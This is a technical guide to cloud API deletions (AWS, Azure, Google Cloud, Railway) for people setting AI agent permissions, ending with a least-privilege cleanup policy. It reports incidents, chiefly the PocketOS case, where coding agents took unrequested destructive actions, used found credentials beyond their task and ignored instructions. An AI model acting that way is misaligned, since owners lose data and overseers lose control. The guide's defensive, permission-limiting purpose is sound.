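If the company also wants to give up the domain, letting it expire is better than deleting it. AWS doesn't refund the unused time, so deleting early saves nothing on the registration, and it forfeits the 44-day late renewal period. Before the domain expires, the owner should change every login that uses an email address at the domain, because the next holder can receive password resets sent to that address. That risk alone usually makes it worth renewing a domain that has served customers or staff for years.

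## Which of these losses an agent can cause with a single API call

Some of the deletions described so far are final as soon as the provider answers the request, and others leave the owner weeks to cancel. Anyone who sets an agent's permissions can sort them by asking three questions about each call:

1. After one successful call, can the owner restore the earlier state alone?
2. How long does that remain true?
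3. Does anything prompt the owner to act in that time?

An owner can recover a resource "alone" if they need no special help from the provider's staff and don't depend on what strangers do. If the owner can't recover it alone, the loss counts as immediate, even if owners often get the resource back in such cases. If the owner can, but only until a deadline, the loss counts as delayed, though the delay is of little use to an owner who never learns that the deadline is approaching.

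These questions don't measure the damage, which can be greater from a delayed loss than from an immediate one. Scheduling the deletion of the key to a company's archives causes a delayed loss that could ruin the company, whereas nobody will regret the immediate loss of an address that a test system used for an afternoon.

### Calls and commands

A single command can send one API call or thousands. `aws ec2 release-address` sends one. `aws s3 rb --force` deletes the files in a bucket and then sends DeleteBucket, and `terraform destroy` sends calls to delete everything in a configuration.

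Providers check permissions for each API call, so a policy can't forbid the `rb --force` command itself. Whoever writes the policy has to know which calls a command sends and in what order, because `rb --force` deletes the files before it calls DeleteBucket, and denying that last call doesn't protect them.

An option with "force" in its name may only skip a confirmation prompt, or it may make a deletion permanent. The AWS PowerShell command `Remove-SECSecret`, which deletes a stored password or other secret, accepts both `-Force` and `-DeleteWithNoRecovery`. `-Force` only skips a prompt on the user's own computer, while `-DeleteWithNoRecovery` changes the request so that nobody can recover the secret. On the ordinary AWS command line, the destructive option is called `--force-delete-without-recovery`. An agent that habitually adds "force" to get past prompts could easily confuse these options.

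One call can also make the provider delete many resources. Deleting an Azure storage account removes everything in it. At AWS, the DeleteStack call deletes every resource that a CloudFormation template created, except those the template marks for keeping. If the stack has its own service role, AWS uses that role's permissions instead of the caller's. An agent without permission to release an IP address could therefore still release one by deleting the stack that contains it.

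Agents can make many calls in a row. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports an alleged case involving Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, with more than 460 files deleted per second. A single call is still the right unit for a permission review, because requiring a second call protects the owner only if that call needs a different permission, another person or a waiting period.

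### The main calls compared

The table gives the normal case for each call. "Second call" marks a permanent loss that is possible only after an earlier deletion.

| Call | Preconditions | Immediate effect | Time to recover | Who may take the identifier | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS: ReleaseAddress | Detached, except in the default VPC | Address returns to the pool | No guaranteed time | Any AWS customer | Immediate |
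| Azure: delete a static address | Detached | Address returns to the pool | None | Any Azure customer | Immediate |
| Google Cloud: delete a static address | Not in use | Address returns to the pool | None | Any Google Cloud customer | Immediate |
| S3: DeleteBucket, global name | Empty | Name becomes free | No guaranteed time | Any account in the partition | Immediate |
| Google Cloud: delete a bucket | Empty | Name becomes free | 7 days by default, if nobody takes the name | Anyone, with proof for domain names | Immediate |
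| Azure: delete a storage account | No lock | All its data becomes inaccessible | 14 days, without a guarantee | Any Azure customer, after about 14 days | Immediate |
| Azure: delete a DNS zone | No lock | All its records disappear | None | Possibly another Azure customer | Immediate |
| AWS KMS: DeleteImportedKeyMaterial | Imported key, no copy | Key unusable | None | Nobody | Immediate |
| Google Cloud KMS: destroy a version of an import-only key | Zero waiting period, no copy | Material destroyed | None | Nobody | Immediate |
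| AWS Secrets Manager: DeleteSecret, forced | No replicas | Secret destroyed | None | Only the same account | Immediate |
| AWS Secrets Manager: DeleteSecret, ordinary | No replicas | Secret unreadable | 7 to 30 days | Only the same account | Delayed |
| AWS KMS: ScheduleKeyDeletion | None | Key unusable | 7 to 30 days | Nobody | Delayed |
| Google Cloud KMS: destroy a key version | None by default | Version unusable | 24 hours to 120 days | Nobody | Delayed |
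| Azure Key Vault: delete a vault | No lock | Vault and contents unusable | 7 to 90 days, unless someone purges it | Presumably any Azure customer, afterwards | Delayed |
| Route 53: DeleteDomain, .com | Transfer lock off | Domain stops working | 30 days, for a fee | Anyone, after about 35 days | Delayed |
| Azure Key Vault: purge a vault | Already deleted, no purge protection | Vault and contents destroyed | None | Presumably any Azure customer | Second call |

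Google Cloud buckets and Azure storage accounts count as immediate losses because their owners can't be sure of getting them back, although they often do.

AWS's page for *DeleteImportedKeyMaterial* describes the key as "temporarily unusable" after the call, but doesn't mention the case where the owner has no copy of the key material to reimport. An agent that consulted only that page would conclude that the call is reversible.

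Deletions other than purging may also take a second call, because several preconditions in the table need their own call. This extra step often produces an error message or a visible failure when the resource is in daily use. But if the resource is unused, someone may have taken the step long ago, so the address is already detached from its server, the bucket is empty, or the vault has been soft-deleted for a month. A cleanup agent looks for exactly these resources and can lose each of them with one call.

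A precondition for deleting one resource can also lead a caller to delete another. In *Unable delete Route53 hostedzones*, a user couldn't delete a hosted zone because it contained DNSSEC signing keys. The user had already tried to remove the key in KMS, but the error remained.

### Forced deletion in AWS Secrets Manager

AWS Secrets Manager stores passwords, access tokens and other credentials, and gives them to programs that have permission. According to AWS's *DeleteSecret*, an ordinary deletion has a recovery window of 7 to 30 days, 30 by default. Nobody can read the secret during the window, but the owner can cancel the deletion with RestoreSecret. Deleting keys in AWS KMS works almost the same way.

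The same operation also accepts an instruction to skip the window:

```
aws secretsmanager delete-secret --secret-id SECRET --force-delete-without-recovery
```

An agent can permanently delete an AWS Secrets Manager secret with a single DeleteSecret call by setting ForceDeleteWithoutRecovery. AWS KMS has no such option for a whole key. A policy that allows secretsmanager:DeleteSecret without conditions permits both versions of the call, so an agent with permission to make a reversible deletion can also make an irreversible one.

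AWS introduced forced deletion in August 2018 for automated jobs that delete and recreate secrets (AWS, 2018). Secrets keep their names during the recovery window, so a script that rebuilds a test system can't create them again under the same names. Purging has become routine at Azure for the same reason. Forced deletion is reasonable for a database password, because an administrator can set a new one. It is much more dangerous for a secret that exists nowhere else, such as the passphrase to an encrypted backup.

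With forced deletion, AWS also doesn't return its usual "not found" error if the secret doesn't exist. An agent that mistypes a name could therefore report that it has removed a leaked password while the password is still there.

AWS deletes a secret's replicas in other Regions immediately, with no recovery window, but the primary secret still holds the value. An agent cannot delete a primary that has replicas without first removing them in a separate call.

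### One call followed by silence

There is a good case for letting agents make deletions that the owner can cancel. A key stops working as soon as someone schedules its deletion, so most wrong choices quickly cause visible failures. If the request triggers an alarm and someone reads it, the mistake causes an outage and takes a few minutes' work to fix. Refusing all deletions would let unused keys and passwords pile up, and an intruder may find a forgotten password that still works.

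However, the deletion needs no further action. An agent can send one ScheduleKeyDeletion call and shut down, and AWS will destroy the key 30 days later. Microsoft's *Azure Key Vault recovery management with soft delete and purge protection* confirms that Azure's purge protection only postpones the same outcome. A disabled key, by contrast, still exists even if everyone forgets about it.

How much a window helps depends on the chance that someone notices. If the chance of noticing and cancelling is *p* on each day, the chance of losing the key after *n* days is

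(1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* at 10%, the owner loses the key 48% of the time with a 7-day window, 4% with 30 days and less than 0.01% with 90. With *p* at zero, as when a disk keeps running without its key, the loss is certain however long the window is. The formula is too optimistic because it treats the days as independent, when a team that ignored an alarm on Monday will probably ignore it on Tuesday.

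The providers do little by default to raise *p*. According to AWS's *Schedule key deletion*, CloudTrail records an entry when someone schedules a deletion and another when the key is deleted. But a log entry reaches a person only if the customer has set up an alarm. It therefore seems sensible to treat a delayed loss as immediate until the request triggers an alarm that the agent can't turn off and somebody is responsible for answering.

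### Nine seconds at PocketOS

The best-documented recent case of an agent causing an immediate loss involved a database. PocketOS makes software with which rental companies, mostly car rental firms, manage reservations and customers. It kept its data at Railway, a company that hosts applications. According to its founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, this happened on Friday 24 April 2026:

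1. An agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, which is for testing. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6.
2. It came across credentials that didn't match, and tried to solve the problem by deleting a volume, Railway's term for a virtual disk. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It looked for an API token and found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove domain names.
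4. It sent a single call, volumeDelete, with the identifier of a volume. That volume held the production database.

The deletion took nine seconds, and the API required no confirmation. PocketOS lost access to its backups at the same time. Crane writes that Railway stored the backups on the same volume, and quotes Railway documentation stating that wiping a volume deletes all its backups.

Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives Railway's account of the call. The call triggered further deletions that made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard, but Railway also keeps copies elsewhere in case a data centre fails. The customer could not restore those copies itself.

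PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup. On Saturday, people arrived to collect cars, but the rental companies had no records of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct them from payments, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data.

The deleted data was recoverable. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces Crane's message of 27 April, which says that Railway's chief executive had told him of the recovery. Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all its data back. The OECD's incident record, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups* (2026), lists significant data loss, which was accurate only for the first few days.

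The loss was still immediate in the sense used here. PocketOS couldn't undo the call on its own, and for three days its data depended on copies its founder didn't know about.

In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), another customer had already asked Railway for help after losing a volume on 13 April. A Railway employee answered that volumeDelete was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour recovery window applied only to deletions in the dashboard. Scripts and agents that used the API therefore had no recovery window. Railway had software for delaying deletions, and an earlier article by Abdelwahab shows delay as its default.

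Within a week, Railway extended the 48-hour waiting period to API calls, as its *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced on 1 May. According to a support answer in *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*, Railway also emails the workspace's administrators a link that cancels the deletion, so the owner can now undo the call without help. AWS doesn't send a notification by default when someone schedules a key's deletion.

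Two days would have been more than enough for PocketOS, since Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes. But it is too short if an agent deletes a volume early on Friday evening and nobody needs the volume or reads the email before Monday morning.

### Are valid credentials enough?

Crane argues that a destructive call should require a confirmation that an agent can't complete, such as typing the volume's name or approving the deletion by text message or email. The Daily WTF, a website about software failures, disagrees. It argues that most cloud APIs have no such step, and that proper credentials are enough for the provider to assume the deletion is intended. It says customers should instead limit what each key can do and keep keys out of plain text files. Abdelwahab, describing the provider's side, also says that the operation runs once the caller authenticates, as deployment scripts expect.

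The weakness in this reply is that a credential can permit actions it was not created for. PocketOS created its token to manage domain names, but the API accepted it for deleting a database. Railway's tokens can cover an account, a workspace or a project, so Crane overstates the case when he writes that they have no scopes, though this one did cover a whole account. The narrowest token The Daily WTF's writer could create still allowed any operation within one environment. A token limited to staging would have prevented the deletion, but one for managing production domains would still have allowed it. The reply is much more convincing for AWS, where a policy could have allowed only the domain operations.

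Crane's proposals aren't equally good either. An agent can type a name as easily as a person can, but having to supply it might catch a wrong target, because a volume's name can reveal that it belongs to production while its identifier is a string of random characters. Approval by phone or email is a barrier if the agent can't read the messages, and AWS already uses it for some domain deletions. But it would also stop every overnight script that removes temporary resources, and a person who has to approve fifty requests a day will soon approve them without reading them.

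A delay avoids most of these problems, because the script gets its normal response and the owner has time to object. For data and keys, Railway's solution is therefore better than either side's. It works less well for IP addresses and bucket names, because the provider would also have to keep other customers from taking the identifier. Confirmation makes more sense for those, and customers can arrange it themselves by giving only people permission to delete or release them.

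Crane also asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and listed the rules it had broken. Crane treats this as a confession. The Daily WTF objects that a language model generates plausible text from the rules and events in its context, so its answer isn't evidence of what caused the call. That seems right, but Crane's main conclusion doesn't depend on the agent's answer. The agent had been given written instructions against destructive actions, and it deleted the volume anyway.

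### Other incidents and tests

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells protection against this, and a collection of cases can't show how often agents go wrong, but the reports keep coming:

- In December 2025, according to Crane, a Cursor agent acknowledged an instruction not to run anything and then ran more commands. A member of Cursor's team admitted a critical bug.
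- In July 2026, the Russian news site SecurityLab reported that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a production database for a test one and destroyed it. Backups saved only part of the data.
- An agent with access to a production server reportedly wiped the finished edit of a television season, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*.
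- Another agent, which was supposed to renumber pages, deleted a law professor's syllabus and a year of lecture notes, as told in Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*.

None of these cases involves an encryption key, an IP address or a bucket name. This may be because agents handle files and databases more often. Another possible reason is that people notice a missing database within minutes, whereas a lost key can go unnoticed for months and data sent to a released address may reach a stranger without causing any failure.

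*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) introduces UnderSpecBench, which tests whether coding agents given vague instructions for running live systems stay on the intended target and within scope. Earlier tests measured only whether an agent finished the task or restored the service, so an agent could score well even if it deleted the wrong volume along the way. The paper also lists irreversible actions by several agents, including Replit's, Cursor's and Google's Gemini CLI.

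*InfraBench* (2026) has agents operate running infrastructure and monitors them for side effects such as destructive file operations and attempts to bypass privileges. Anthropic's model Fable 5 caused none of these in 36 trials. That is encouraging, but it is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 8% at 95% confidence. Even at 1%, an agent that does 1,000 tasks a year would make about ten such mistakes. A company can tolerate that if it can undo each one, but not if one of them releases the IP address listed in every partner's firewall.

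### A permission review for a cleanup agent

Suppose a company wants an agent to look for unused resources in its AWS account every month. The account contains both test and production systems, and the agent currently has administrator access. The company goes through the calls the agent might use:

| Call | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| DisableKey | Allow | Can cause an outage, but enabling the key ends it |
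| ScheduleKeyDeletion, test keys | Allow with 30 days | The team can cancel |
| ScheduleKeyDeletion, other keys | Leave for a person | Somebody has to check what depends on the key |
| DeleteSecret, test secrets | Allow with 30 days | The team can cancel |
| DeleteSecret, other secrets | Leave for a person | The secret may exist nowhere else |
| DeleteSecret, forced | Deny | No recovery, and no need for it in a monthly cleanup |
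| DeleteImportedKeyMaterial | Deny | Final if nobody kept a copy |
| DeleteBucket | Deny | An empty bucket takes up no storage |
| ReleaseAddress | Leave for a person | Partners may still have the address in their firewalls |
| DeleteHostedZone, DeleteDomain | Leave for a person | Both can take a whole domain offline |
| DeleteStack | Leave for a person | May use another role's permissions |

AWS rejects the agent's request whether the company has chosen "deny" or "leave for a person", but the agent's instructions differ. Under "leave for a person", the agent writes a report that names the resource, gives the evidence that nobody uses it and includes the exact command. A colleague then checks the report and runs the command under a different role.

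Administrator access with a list of exceptions would be a poor way to carry this out, because the list would miss some of AWS's thousands of operations. The company should remove the administrator access and allow only what the task needs:

```
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Sid": "LookAndUndo",
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": [
        "kms:ListKeys",
        "kms:DescribeKey",
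        "kms:GetKeyLastUsage",
        "kms:DisableKey",
        "kms:EnableKey",
        "kms:CancelKeyDeletion",
        "secretsmanager:ListSecrets",
        "secretsmanager:DescribeSecret",
        "secretsmanager:RestoreSecret",
        "ec2:DescribeAddresses",
        "s3:ListAllMyBuckets",
        "route53:ListHostedZones"
      ],
      "Resource": "*"
    },
    {
      "Sid": "ScheduleTestKeys",
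      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "kms:ScheduleKeyDeletion",
      "Resource": "*",
      "Condition": {
        "StringEquals": {"aws:ResourceTag/Environment": "test"},
        "NumericGreaterThanEquals": {
          "kms:ScheduleKeyDeletionPendingWindowInDays": "30"
        }
      }
    },
    {
      "Sid": "DeleteTestSecrets",
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "secretsmanager:DeleteSecret",
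      "Resource": "*",
      "Condition": {
        "StringEquals": {"aws:ResourceTag/Environment": "test"}
      }
    },
    {
      "Sid": "NeverForce",
      "Effect": "Deny",
      "Action": "secretsmanager:DeleteSecret",
      "Resource": "*",
      "Condition": {
        "Bool": {"secretsmanager:ForceDeleteWithoutRecovery": "true"}
      }
    },
    {
      "Sid": "NoShortWindow",
      "Effect": "Deny",
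      "Action": "secretsmanager:DeleteSecret",
      "Resource": "*",
      "Condition": {
        "NumericLessThan": {"secretsmanager:RecoveryWindowInDays": "30"}
      }
    }
  ]
}
```

A key or secret without the "test" tag counts as production, so a forgotten tag leads to an extra report rather than a deletion. The agent has no permission to change tags, policies or alarms. It can cancel a key's deletion and reschedule it, but because of the 30-day minimum, this can only postpone the date. The company also has to check the policies attached to the keys and secrets themselves, because those policies can grant the agent further permissions.

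The policy limits only the role, so an agent that finds other credentials can bypass it. The agent at PocketOS used a token it had found on the machine, and the same could happen here if a settings file contains an administrator's credentials. The company should therefore run the agent on a machine that holds no other credentials. It can also use a service control policy to deny the most dangerous calls across the whole account, exempting only the role people use to make them.

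Before the first run, an administrator can check individual decisions without deleting anything:

```
aws iam simulate-principal-policy --policy-source-arn ROLE_ARN --action-names ec2:ReleaseAddress kms:DeleteImportedKeyMaterial s3:DeleteBucket
```

Each of the three should come back as "implicitDeny", which means that nothing allows it.

Suppose the agent then finds 40 detached addresses, 12 unread test secrets, five idle test keys and one production key that nobody seems to use. It schedules the 17 test secrets and keys for deletion, disables the production key and reports the addresses. If all of these judgements are wrong, the company still holds the 40 addresses, but it has an outage to repair and 30 days to cancel the deletions.
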